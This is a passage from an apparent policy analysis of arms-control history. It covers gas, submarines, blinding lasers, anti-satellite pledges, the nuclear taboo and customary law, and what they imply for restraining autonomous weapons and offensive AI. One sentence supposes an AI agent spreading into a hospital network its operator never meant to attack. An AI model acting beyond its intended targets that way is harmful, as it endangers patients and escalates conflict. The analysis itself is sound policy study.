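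It's hard to tell from such a list which factors made restraints succeed. Scharre and Lamberth drew the criteria from the same history they are meant to explain, and some are difficult to judge independently of the outcome. Gas looks like a weapon of low military value partly because armies stopped using it. Perceived horror is also hard to judge, and they admit that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. When a case breaks one criterion, another can usually account for it. For example, the American–Soviet missile treaties worked despite very complicated rules, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to there being only two parties and to the limits applying in peacetime. That is plausible, but such a flexible explanation could fit almost any result. The criteria are most useful as questions to ask about a new weapon, and individual cases show better how the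 factors interact.

### Poison gas: a rule that failed and then held

In 1899 European governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody knew then whether gas would be useful in war. France tried tear gas grenades in August 1914 without much effect. Germany, afraid of missing a valuable weapon, fired thousands of shells filled with irritants, which also failed. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers.

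Britain and France protested that Germany's use of gas was illegal. Germany answered that the declaration covered only projectiles, and it had used canisters. That reading was correct, though Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Britain used chlorine from canisters a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells without pretending to obey the rule. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than one per cent of the dead, and had little effect on the result.

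The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in general. It did not ban possession, and many governments declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first. By the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded. Yet apart from isolated incidents in Poland, neither side used gas on European battlefields, even while both were destroying cities from the air.

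Scharre and Lamberth think the protocol helped by giving everyone the same simple rule, but they don't consider it decisive. By then commanders knew that gas was unlikely to win a battle and that the enemy would respond with gas of its own. This account fits the exceptions well, since most of the victims could not retaliate in kind. Italy had joined the protocol, but it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan used gas in China, which had no chemical weapons, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust. In later decades Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen, Iraq used them extensively against Iran, and Bashar al-Assad's government used them against Syrians, both before and after it joined the 1993 treaty that bans them completely. The Iran-Iraq war fits less well because, according to Scharre and Lamberth, both sides used gas, though Iraq used far more.

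States that acquired chemical weapons later behaved much like those that had written the rule against using them, and whom a government was fighting mattered more than whether it had helped make the rule. Italy and Japan had signed the protocol in 1925, while Iraq and Syria built their arsenals decades later, and all four used gas when they expected no retaliation.

But fear of retaliation can't explain everything. By 2022 states had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared chemical weapons under international inspection. A government that destroys its chemical weapons can no longer retaliate with them, so it must be relying on something else, such as other weapons, the inspectors or a belief that decent states don't use gas. This stronger norm took most of a century to develop, and it followed a war in which armies used gas on a vast scale.

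### Submarines: a rule that crews could not follow

The old law of naval war allowed a warship to attack an enemy warship without warning. It had to warn a merchant ship and give it a chance to surrender, and could sink it only after providing for the crew's safety. These rules were reasonable for a large surface ship, but a submarine depends on staying hidden, is very vulnerable on the surface and has no room for another ship's crew.

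Germany mostly followed the rule at the start of the First World War. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on or ram submarines, which made it dangerous for a submarine to surface and give a warning. Britain also declared the North Sea a military area, and in February 1915 Germany replied by declaring a war zone around the British Isles where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides limit submarine attacks on merchant ships; Germany agreed, but Britain refused. After a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people, American protests led Germany to restrain its crews for a while, but it abandoned all restraint in January 1917.

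The naval powers had seen this happen and still wrote the same rule into treaties in 1930 and 1936. Britain had proposed banning submarines altogether, but France and others said the problem was how navies used them. Germany joined late. The 1919 peace treaty had forbidden it to have submarines, and it accepted the 1936 rules after it had begun building submarines again. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey those rules. Britain again armed its merchant ships, which could now also report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. The United States, which had helped write the rule, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

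The newcomer tried to follow the rule for a few weeks, and one of the states that had written it dropped it on its first day at war. The rule was binding, fairly clear and backed by strong disapproval of violations, but a submarine crew that followed it risked death. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have worked better, since a navy without submarines would have had none to misuse in wartime. But the states that wanted submarines had already rejected a ban.

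### Blinding lasers: a ban agreed in time

By the early 1990s, lasers were good enough that armies might soon have used them to blind enemy soldiers permanently. In 1995, members of the CCW banned weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Because the ban depends on a weapon's purpose rather than a laser's power, improvements in technology have not made it obsolete. Scharre and Lamberth report that many armed forces could build such weapons but that none has fielded them.

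This is the most encouraging precedent for acting early, but Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a report by a Canadian disarmament group, calls it a "major exception" and notes that governments banned most other weapons only after seeing the harm they did. The laser ban also took very little away from armies, which may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind a person temporarily, to disable an enemy in much the same way. Since the ban, no government at war has believed that the forbidden weapon might save it, as happened with earlier bans in 1915 and 1939. States that acquired military lasers after 1995 have complied with the ban, but they had few reasons to break it.

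### Anti-satellite tests: a pledge with one important member

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both showed that they could destroy satellites, then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s without a formal agreement. This informal restraint did not bind states that acquired the capability later. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, and India did the same in 2019. The United States and Russia didn't keep to it either. The United States shot down a failing satellite in 2008, and Russia destroyed an old one in November 2021. Such tests can leave thousands of pieces of debris in orbit for years, threatening all countries' spacecraft, including the tester's own.

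In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles that fly directly from Earth to hit a satellite, and said it wanted this to become a new international norm. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all states to make the same promise. By late 2023, 37 countries had made it, including Canada, Japan, Britain and every member of the European Union.

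Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The other 36 states that made the pledge had never destroyed a satellite with a missile. The norm therefore has many members, but it lacks most of the states that are critical by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition.

No state carried out another destructive test in the two years after the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked. After the United States shot down a satellite in 2008, eleven years passed before the next destructive test, even though no pledge was in place. A country that has shown it can hit a satellite has little reason to do it again, so the United States gave up little by promising not to. It could keep its missiles and test them against targets that leave no debris in orbit. A country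 that has not yet shown that its own missile works might see the same promise as an attempt by the established powers to keep their lead.

### How autonomous weapons and offensive AI compare

The military value of autonomous weapons makes them hard to restrain. They can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and they can replace soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that an attacker would therefore lose fewer people in an offensive war and face less political backlash. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* calls for a binding duty to keep humans in control, but acknowledges that states find the military value of autonomy hard to give up and that arms control in general is in decline. AI systems that break into computers are also attractive, because they risk no soldiers and their owners can often deny responsibility. Either technology would be harder for armies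 to give up than blinding lasers, which they could abandon with almost no military loss.

Neither autonomous weapons nor offensive AI causes a distinctive wound, like blindness or burned lungs, that would make it seem especially horrific. Cyberattacks often cause harm indirectly. When an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, patients may suffer or die, but there may be no photograph that connects their deaths to the attack. Fear of escalation may be a better argument for restraint, since Scharre and Lamberth count instability as a kind of horror. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that wars with few casualties on the attacker's side will be easier to start and could then grow.

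How clear a ban is depends on what states choose to prohibit. "No AI" is far vaguer than "no gas", because armies also use AI for maintenance schedules and image processing. States could evade a ban modelled on the laser ban, which would forbid weapons "specifically designed" to select people as targets. A drone built to find vehicles might need only new software to find people, and a government could deny having designed it for that. A ban based on what a system can do, the approach the chair of the CCW's expert group prefers, would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many weapons that armies already own.

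Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans do better than partial ones, but a rule against hunting people is also hard to classify as either. It completely bans one kind of weapon, but for a drone that can attack both vehicles and people, it works like the old bombing rules, which allowed some targets, forbade others, and failed. A ban on all small armed drones would avoid this problem and be easier to monitor, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, but armies would have to give up much more.

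The submarine case shows the risk of making rules that crews can't follow. If a person must approve every strike, the drone needs a working connection just when the enemy is trying hardest to cut it. If the connection fails, its users must either give up the attack or break the rule, much like a submarine captain deciding whether to surface. Limits on area, duration and type of target don't create this dilemma, because users can satisfy them before launch. This is a practical argument for defining human control as judgement before launch, although that definition allows much more autonomy.

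Accidents can also end restraint. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended. An AI agent that spreads to a hospital network its operator never meant to attack could have the same effect, because the victim would see only the attack and might not believe it was an accident.

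Checking compliance is difficult because an autonomous drone can look identical to a remotely controlled one, and its owner can change the software after an inspector leaves. Intrusions into computer networks are often hard to trace to a government. Restraint is also harder because dozens of countries and companies can build drones or adapt AI models, whereas Cold War agreements often needed only two powers. An informal agreement to limit missile exports has already struggled with the spread of unmanned aircraft.

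The threat of retaliation restrained the use of gas because retaliation would have added a new kind of suffering to the war. The threat of retaliation with autonomous drones is a much weaker deterrent. Two armies that already attack each other with piloted drones would hardly notice the difference if one of them answered autonomous attacks with its own. In cyberspace, a victim who doesn't know who attacked can't retaliate. The threat might be stronger for AI control of nuclear launch, because everybody would be frightened if a rival copied it, but neither side could easily see whether the other had done so.

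Lamberth and Scharre note that it is sometimes easier to ban a weapon before armed forces depend on it, as with blinding lasers. That opportunity has passed for autonomous weapons that aim at radars, since the Harpy and similar munitions are already in service. Autonomous weapons designed to hunt people may still be closer to where blinding lasers were in 1995, but armies have a stronger military reason to build them than they had to build the lasers.

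### The nuclear comparison

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas drew three lessons for military AI from the control of nuclear weapons. He argued that building norms into institutions can slow or even reverse a weapon's spread, that communities of experts who share an understanding of the danger can help start arms control, and that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents". These are failures that arise because a system is complicated and its parts affect each other quickly, even if nobody does anything unusual. He therefore concluded that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

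The history of nuclear proliferation supports the first lesson. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, and today nine do. But Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the treaty's success to the difficulty of building a bomb, which requires rare materials and large facilities that take years to build and that other countries can often detect. Copying software requires nothing comparable. Training the most advanced AI models requires enormous numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so states could restrict access at that stage. But once someone has published or stolen a trained model, running it takes much less computing power than training it.

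The lesson about experts transfers more easily, since engineers in rival countries can agree about how a system fails even when their governments agree on little else. However, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a discussion of Maas's later work, observes that his approach requires tolerating small, informal groups of like-minded states that set the norms. Such groups can move faster than a forum that needs everyone's consent, but they leave out more states, which gives newcomers a reason to say that the rule isn't theirs.

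Maas's warning about accidents affects what the norm should require. If he is right, a state could sincerely follow a rule on human control and still cause the disaster the rule was meant to prevent, which makes simple prohibitions more attractive than standards of supervision. Maas acknowledges important differences between nuclear weapons and AI, and McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some people think nuclear analogies distract from what is new about AI. The comparison is least reliable on proliferation, where the difference in materials matters most. It is more useful on accidents, because nuclear forces also depend on complicated systems under time pressure.

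### Can states restrict a use if they can't restrict the technology?

Some sceptics conclude that controlling the military use of AI is hopeless because AI is general-purpose software. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree. They compare AI to electricity and say that promising not to use it in war would be like promising in the 1890s not to use industry. Civilian railways carried troops, and nobody could have said which factories counted as military.

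States have successfully restricted particular uses of industrial technology without restricting the technology itself. They gave up expanding bullets on the battlefield while police and hunters kept using them. Chlorine is banned as a weapon, but it is still an ordinary industrial chemical more than a century after Ypres. The rules on submarines and bombing failed, but not because submarines were hard to define or because the rules required anyone to give up engines. Project Ploughshares applies the same reasoning to AI and proposes banning its use to select and attack people. It goes too far in saying that such use already clearly violates international law, which lawyers dispute, but a government can forbid an act without first settling whether an older law covers it.

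The reply refutes the claim that no AI weapon can be banned. A practical difficulty remains, because a restriction on use lets everyone keep the means of breaking it. Stockpiles of gas helped deter its use on the battlefield, since each side knew the other could retaliate. But stockpiles can also make it easier to break a rule when a war is going badly. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that restraint in the world wars might have been easier if armies had not already owned the weapons.

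The difficulty is greater for offensive AI because defenders need the same flaw-finding systems as attackers. States can still draw a clear line on use by forbidding anyone to let an AI agent break into a network without the owner's permission. But an army that wanted chemical weapons had to manufacture shells and train troops to handle them, while someone with a capable AI agent may only have to change its target.

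## Did later nuclear states accept the norm against nuclear use?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the nuclear powers have never accepted a treaty that forbids it. In 1996 the World Court advised that nuclear use is "generally" unlawful, but it could not say whether this holds for a state whose survival is at stake. Any rule against using the bomb is therefore largely informal. India, Pakistan and North Korea built their weapons after the older powers had gone decades without using theirs, so their behavior is the closest historical test of whether newcomers accept an informal norm against using a weapon.

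### Taboo, tradition or caution?

In the 1950s, American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's most senior military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". Tannenwald (2005) argues in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that a taboo developed instead, a de facto prohibition on the first use of any nuclear weapon, however small. Like Finnemore and Sikkink, she distinguishes the norm, which is a belief about using the bomb, from how states behave.

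Much of Tannenwald's American evidence concerns what officials said and which options they ruled out. In October 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, reportedly complained that "we must manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". Dulles wanted nuclear weapons that the army could use on a battlefield, so he had no motive to invent an obstacle. In *The Great Unraveling*, she recounts that in 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, conceded that very small nuclear weapons might be militarily useful but still opposed acquiring them just to break down the distinction between nuclear and conventional war.

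Some of this evidence fits plain caution equally well. President Kennedy said in 1962 that nobody could prevent escalation after a decision to use nuclear weapons, and a leader who believes that doesn't need a moral objection to avoid using them. Tannenwald's better arguments concern how the taboo arose. On her account, the strategic stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo had already begun to emerge. The anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons pushed for a ban on nuclear use, and the US government opposed every such effort. It would hardly have done so if the norm had simply served American interests. But a norm that started outside the US government may still have little influence on a president's decision about whether to use the bomb.

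Other scholars make the weaker claim that non-use is a tradition, which leaders keep because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. The political scientist T. V. Paul, who later wrote a book defending this view, used the word "taboo" in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (Paul, 1995), but only in a "figurative and loose sense". The two views overlap, because Tannenwald accepts that a taboo can work through fear of other people's disapproval as well as through conscience. A new nuclear state could therefore comply with the norm without believing in it.

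### Wars against opponents without the bomb

Wars in which only one side has nuclear weapons are a better test of whether anything besides deterrence restrains a nuclear state, because two nuclear-armed enemies can each retaliate. Paul counts ten significant wars of this kind between 1950 and 1991. The side without nuclear weapons took the offensive in five of them, as when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 and when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982. The United States did not use nuclear weapons to win in Korea or Vietnam, the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan, and China did not use them against Vietnam in 1979.

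Paul argues that the attackers were counting partly on the taboo, since they could not retaliate in kind and no treaty protected them. But his own article gives several other possible reasons for their confidence. Most of these wars were over limited aims, which a nuclear state could concede without ruin. A nuclear strike often can't achieve such aims, and it may harm the morale of the nuclear state's own troops. Allies, voters or a superpower might also object.

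A war could show the norm's effect separately from other reasons for restraint only if a nuclear state was losing badly, its enemy had no nuclear-armed protector, and there were targets that a nuclear weapon could usefully destroy. None of the ten wars clearly meets all three conditions. China and North Vietnam had Soviet support when they fought the United States. Afghan guerrillas offered few targets worth a nuclear strike. Argentina had no nuclear protector, but Britain defeated it in ten weeks with conventional forces. The norm probably did add a reason not to use nuclear weapons in these wars, but they were usually an unattractive option already.

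### Kargil and the 2002 standoff

India is an awkward example of a newcomer because it had helped to build the norm that later applied to it, having campaigned for nuclear disarmament for decades before it openly tested weapons in May 1998. Pakistan, which tested its own weapons 17 days after India, is a clearer example.

India and Pakistan's first conflict as declared nuclear powers began in 1999. Pakistan secretly sent hundreds of troops across the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir, to occupy mountain posts near Kargil. India counterattacked and suffered heavy losses, but its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, forbade his forces to cross the line. In early July an Indian official told the United States that India would escalate if Pakistan did not withdraw. The CIA reported that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for possible use, which Pakistani leaders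 later denied. President Clinton then pressed Pakistan's prime minister to pull the troops back.

The political scientist Mario Carranza studied the Kargil war and the 2002 military standoff between India and Pakistan. He concludes that the taboo, not deterrence, explains why neither side used nuclear weapons. In his account, the taboo worked "instrumentally", meaning that leaders expected nuclear use to damage their reputation, whether or not they thought it wrong. He argues that India's private threat to escalate at Kargil shows that Pakistan's arsenal had not deterred India.

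Tannenwald doubts this in a 2021 essay for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. She cites accounts that Vajpayee seriously worried that Pakistan might launch a nuclear strike if he widened the war. India also accepted heavy losses to keep the fighting around Kargil, though it had been readier to invade Pakistan in 1965 and 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons. But she also finds support for Carranza. Indian officials said they had stayed behind the line mainly out of concern for world opinion, and the army chief wrote to his commanders that nuclear weapons "will not be used in war-fighting". She thinks reputation mattered more than conviction, but that the evidence isn't enough to fully separate the two.

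Most of this evidence explains why India did not cross the Line of Control rather than why nobody used a nuclear weapon. India had the stronger conventional army and little reason to use the bomb first. Pakistan was losing and had more reason to consider doing so, but there is much less evidence about its decisions.

During the 2002 standoff, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, warned in April that his country was prepared to use nuclear weapons if war came. In May the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told him by telephone that nuclear use was "unthinkable" because nobody had used the weapon since 1945. Musharraf apparently replied, "I know that." In 2017 he said he had considered using nuclear weapons but decided against it for fear of retaliation. His explanation supports deterrence as the reason for his restraint, though he also recalled sleepless nights over whether he could bring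 himself to use them.

Musharraf may have made his threat mainly to draw in the United States. Tannenwald points out that such a threat works only because outsiders care about the norm, since a nuclear war in South Asia would not have directly endangered the United States. A newcomer can therefore know a norm well and use it as leverage by threatening to break it unless someone helps.

### India's pledge and its drift

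India promised in 1998 not to use nuclear weapons first and never to use them against states that had none. Its practice was consistent with this promise, since it kept warheads separate from their missiles and civilians controlled any decision to use the weapons. The pledge also helped India present itself as a responsible nuclear power, in contrast to Pakistan, and India used that reputation to win a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, signed in 2008.

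India's no-first-use pledge has since weakened. In 2003 India reserved the right to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons, a right the United States also reserved. After attackers from Pakistan killed many people in Mumbai in 2008, some Indian analysts argued that the policy was inadequate. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian policemen, Indian aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan. At an election rally that April, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India was not keeping its nuclear weapons "for Diwali", a festival when people set off fireworks. In August his defence minister said the future of the no-first-use policy would depend on circumstances.

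The political scientist Paul Kapur replies that India still behaves no worse than the superpowers did during the Cold War, when the taboo arose. Tannenwald accepts the comparison but thinks it overlooks how India's position has changed. India had adopted a stricter standard than the superpowers, and she considers its retreat from that standard strong evidence that the taboo is weakening. Kapur's defence also shows how a newcomer can treat its predecessors' worst conduct as the real rule.

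The Stimson Center essay attributes India's drift partly to the lack of foreign protest when it crossed earlier thresholds. A government that complies to protect its reputation will test how much it can do without damaging that reputation. Outside pressure on India and Pakistan was weak from the start, because the United States soon lifted its sanctions to pursue other aims, such as getting Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and using India as a counterweight to China.

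### Pakistan's short-range missiles and North Korea's law

Pakistan rejected India's proposal for a joint no-first-use agreement. It relies on nuclear weapons to make up for its weaker army, and it has built short-range missiles that could deliver nuclear warheads against invading Indian troops. Its strategy threatens early nuclear use on the battlefield, which the taboo forbids, but Pakistan has promised not to use nuclear weapons against states without them.

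Tannenwald finds little evidence that moral concerns would restrain Pakistan's commanders. The army controls the weapons, and few people outside the government debate their use. When President Asif Ali Zardari said in 2008 that Pakistan would never use them first, the army made clear that he had no authority to change the policy. The head of state's acceptance of the norm was therefore not shared by the people who would decide whether to use the weapons. Other researchers think the generals do value non-use, but would abandon it if Pakistan's existence were in danger. India and Pakistan fought again for four days in May 2025, using missiles and drones but again no nuclear weapons.

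North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, has gone further by writing first use into law. A September 2022 law allows it to use nuclear weapons first, for example if an attack on its leaders seems imminent. The law also requires an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. North Korea promises not to use the weapons against non-nuclear states unless they join a nuclear-armed country in attacking it, an exception that could easily include South Korea and Japan.

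North Korea has not used nuclear weapons either, but this is weak evidence that it accepts the norm, because American retaliation would probably destroy its government. North Korean law also allows first use as one military option among others, with none of the reluctance that a taboo implies. Among the newcomers, the norm most influenced India, which also most wanted the older powers' approval.

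### What voters would accept

If the taboo were deeply internalised, ordinary people should reject nuclear use even when it would help their side. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested this on Americans. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the site with nuclear or conventional missiles. Both kinds of strike would kill about the same number of civilians. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 per cent chance of success, but about half did when the conventional strike's chance was cut to 45 per cent. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent, which is closer to Paul's idea of a tradition than to a taboo.

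Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about a nuclear strike with much graver moral consequences. In their scenario, the United States could win a war with Iran either by an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or by a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About 56 per cent of Americans preferred the nuclear strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent if it would kill two million.

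The results from India are similar. The Stimson Center essay reports internet surveys from 2015 in which 90 per cent of respondents agreed that India should not use nuclear weapons unless another country had used them against it. But many abandoned this principle when they read about a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb in Lahore, Pakistan. Even when nuclear and conventional strikes were equally effective and would each kill 1,000 people, 53 per cent supported the nuclear strike. That is much higher than the American figure for a comparable choice, although Indians may feel more directly threatened by a bomb in Lahore than Americans do by one in Syria.

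In a Gallup poll of Pakistanis in March 2019, 60 per cent opposed using nuclear weapons first against India and 28 per cent supported it. The question was general, like the one on which 90 per cent of Indians favoured restraint, so Pakistani opposition might also fall if a poll described a specific emergency.

A president who has to give the order might be far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than survey respondents, whose answers have no consequences. Still, the results make it unlikely that voters are the main restraint on nuclear use. The norm seems to depend more on leaders, diplomats and officers, a small group that a new government can replace quickly.

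### The norm against nuclear testing

States also observe a norm against testing nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which they negotiated in 1996, can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades. The lower figure must count explosions set off together as one test, since India and Pakistan alone reported eleven explosions in May 1998.

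Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1996. All three were newcomers that needed to show that their weapons worked, and all three then stopped, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2017. The norm against testing did not prevent them from acquiring the capability, but they have followed it since, now that they have less to lose by following it. A norm against autonomous weapons might similarly fail to restrain a newcomer while it is proving its technology, then restrain it somewhat afterwards.

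The testing norm also favours the countries that tested most before it formed. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, counts 1,054 American tests and 715 Soviet ones, but only 45 by China, which therefore has less data for improving its warheads with computer simulations. In February 2026 the United States presented evidence that China had secretly tested a weapon in June 2020. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded two explosions 12 seconds apart beneath a Chinese test site. The Americans estimated a yield equivalent to 10 tons of conventional explosive, but Rombach notes that it could have been 200 to 400 tons if China muffled the blast in an underground cavern. The international monitoring system reliably detects nuclear tests only above 500 to 1,000 tons, so the evidence is inconclusive, and China denies the charge.

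This uncertainty may be enough to damage the norm, and the present danger comes from the states that made it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that 188 states have signed the treaty and none is openly violating it. It also notes that President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" in response to the alleged violations, which involve an explosion too small for outsiders to identify. Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, says it would answer any test in kind. Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a senior Russian diplomat urged the nuclear states to keep their moratoria, but called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests.

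### How far the comparison reaches AI weapons

The nuclear record offers some evidence that an informal norm can influence a newcomer that doesn't believe in it. India gained a valuable agreement by appearing responsible. Governments could offer similar rewards, such as access to technology, to states that limit autonomous weapons. India's later drift suggests that governments would also have to object when such a state loosens its limits. The nuclear taboo, like the landmine norm, grew without the support of every major military power.

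Tannenwald also describes a problem that would be worse for AI. Military planners defend smaller, more accurate nuclear weapons as more ethical because they would kill fewer civilians, but this also makes them more tempting to use. The taboo weakens this argument because it covers all nuclear weapons, whatever their size or accuracy. No equally obvious boundary separates autonomous weapons from other weapons, and their makers can argue that greater accuracy justifies using them more.

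A single use of nuclear weapons would be a historic event, and in most countries only the highest leaders could order it. Officers far below them could send out autonomous drones every day. Because armies already use autonomous weapons, a norm against them could not rest on an unbroken record of non-use like the 80-year nuclear one, and it would have to survive frequent breaches.

A nuclear explosion in a war would also be unmistakable, and only nine states could have caused it, so other governments would probably soon know whom to blame. Reputation can restrain a government only if others can tell what happened and who did it, and after an autonomous strike or an AI cyberattack they often can't. Most breaches of an AI norm would be closer to the suspected Chinese test than to Hiroshima. One government would accuse another, the accused would deny it, and they would have no agreed way to settle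 the matter.

A ban on AI authority over nuclear launch would benefit most from the existing taboo against nuclear use, because it concerns the same weapon and the same few states. Two of those states, the United States and China, have already said that humans should control the decision to launch. Compliance would still be hard to check from outside.

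## Does international law bind a state that took no part in making a rule?

India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite a norm that no treaty had turned into law. A legal duty would have given other states stronger grounds to object.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a newcomer could escape a treaty on autonomous weapons by declining to join, as the United States did with the landmine ban. Customary law, once established, also binds states that never agreed to it. A state can therefore be bound by a customary rule even if it rejects a treaty containing the same rule. *A Post-Formation Right of Withdrawal from Customary International Law* (Estreicher, 2010) gives the example of Israel, which will not sign the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions but accepts many of their provisions as binding custom. An informal norm against autonomous weapons would legally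 bind latecomers only if it became customary law.

### Practice, and a belief that the law requires it

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works for the UN General Assembly, set out two requirements for custom in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). States must generally follow a practice, and they must accept it as law, an attitude that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents is only a habit, because nobody thinks the law requires it. The commission calls a rule that governments believe in but don't follow "mere aspiration".

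A practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent. It doesn't have to be universal or old, although some time has to pass. Breaches don't necessarily prevent a rule from forming. A state that breaks a rule and then claims an exception under it tends to confirm the rule. Finnemore and Sikkink interpreted American excuses about landmines in much the same way.

Prohibitions are harder to prove because the practice consists of not doing something. The commission counts inaction only when it is deliberate, so a state with no submarines doesn't count as refraining from using them to sink merchant ships. Even a state that could act may hold back only to save money. Restraint is therefore better evidence of a legal duty when it goes against the state's interests.

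### Whose practice counts most

Some states' conduct matters more than others'. The United Nations commission says that anyone looking for a general practice must consider how far "specially affected" states have taken part. These are the states most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. Nobody could identify a rule about navigation, for example, without looking at what countries that have coasts or register ships do.

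The idea of a "specially affected" state resembles Finnemore and Sikkink's critical state, but the commission adds that "specially affected" does not mean powerful. For rules on foreign investment, it would look at the countries that receive the money as well as those it comes from. By the same reasoning, the specially affected states for autonomous weapons should include countries where others are likely to use them, as well as those that make them. A rule could not form against the practice of the main producers, but their practice alone would not be enough to establish one.

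### How a treaty or a resolution can lead to custom

A treaty rule can match customary law because the negotiators wrote down an existing rule, because the treaty gave definite form to an emerging one, or because states later came to follow the treaty rule as general law. The third is the hardest to show, because the treaty alone can explain why members follow the rule among themselves. The most useful evidence is therefore how non-members behave.

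The American limits on landmines are the kind of practice that could show a customary rule, since the United States was outside the treaty and not bound by it. But successive administrations dropped and restored the limits as if they were free to change them, so there was little sign that they felt a legal duty to keep them.

UN General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of what states think the law is, and a series of them may show a rule emerging, but they can't create customary law on their own, however large the majority. Votes against a resolution, abstentions and statements that it creates no obligations are evidence that states have not accepted it as law.

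### Why latecomers get no exemption

A state can escape a customary rule by becoming a "persistent objector". It has to object while the rule is still forming, make the objection clear to other states, and repeat it when silence would look like consent. If it later drops the objection, the rule binds it, and a new government can't revive the exemption.

*Withdrawing from International Custom* (Bradley and Gulati, 2010) quotes a 2000 statement by a committee of the International Law Association, a private association of lawyers. The committee said the exception does not help states that came into existence after the rule matured, or states "which became involved in the activity in question only at a later stage". It also does not help a state that was already involved and kept quiet.

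The World Court took the same view of new states in 1986. Ruling on a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, it said that existing custom applied to new states "immediately and from that moment onwards", as Dumberry notes in *Incoherent and Ineffective* (2010). Fon and Parisi disagree in *Stability And Change In International Customary Law*, saying that a newly independent state may opt out within a reasonable time. But this exception would not help a long-established country that acquires autonomous weapons in 2035, because it would not be newly independent.

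Objecting in time may not be much protection either. A legal scholar searched for examples in 1985 and found that no state had claimed the exemption outside the two World Court cases from which lawyers derive it. The United States has since claimed it in a suit that Vietnamese victims of Agent Orange brought against American manufacturers. The government told the court in 2005 that any rule against chemical herbicides would not bind a country that had objected to it throughout. But Dumberry also cites the lawyer Jonathan Charney's finding that no objector had effectively kept its exemption once a rule was well accepted.

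### Should states be able to withdraw from custom?

Bradley and Gulati think it odd that a customary rule should be harder to leave than a treaty. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, and states withdrew from multilateral treaties more than 1,500 times between 1945 and 2004. States negotiate treaties carefully and ratify them, but nobody can say exactly how much practice creates a customary rule. Constitutions usually make a rule hard to change only if it was also hard to adopt, whereas customary rules are easier to adopt than treaties and harder to leave. Bradley and Gulati add that states might let more rules form if they knew they could leave later.

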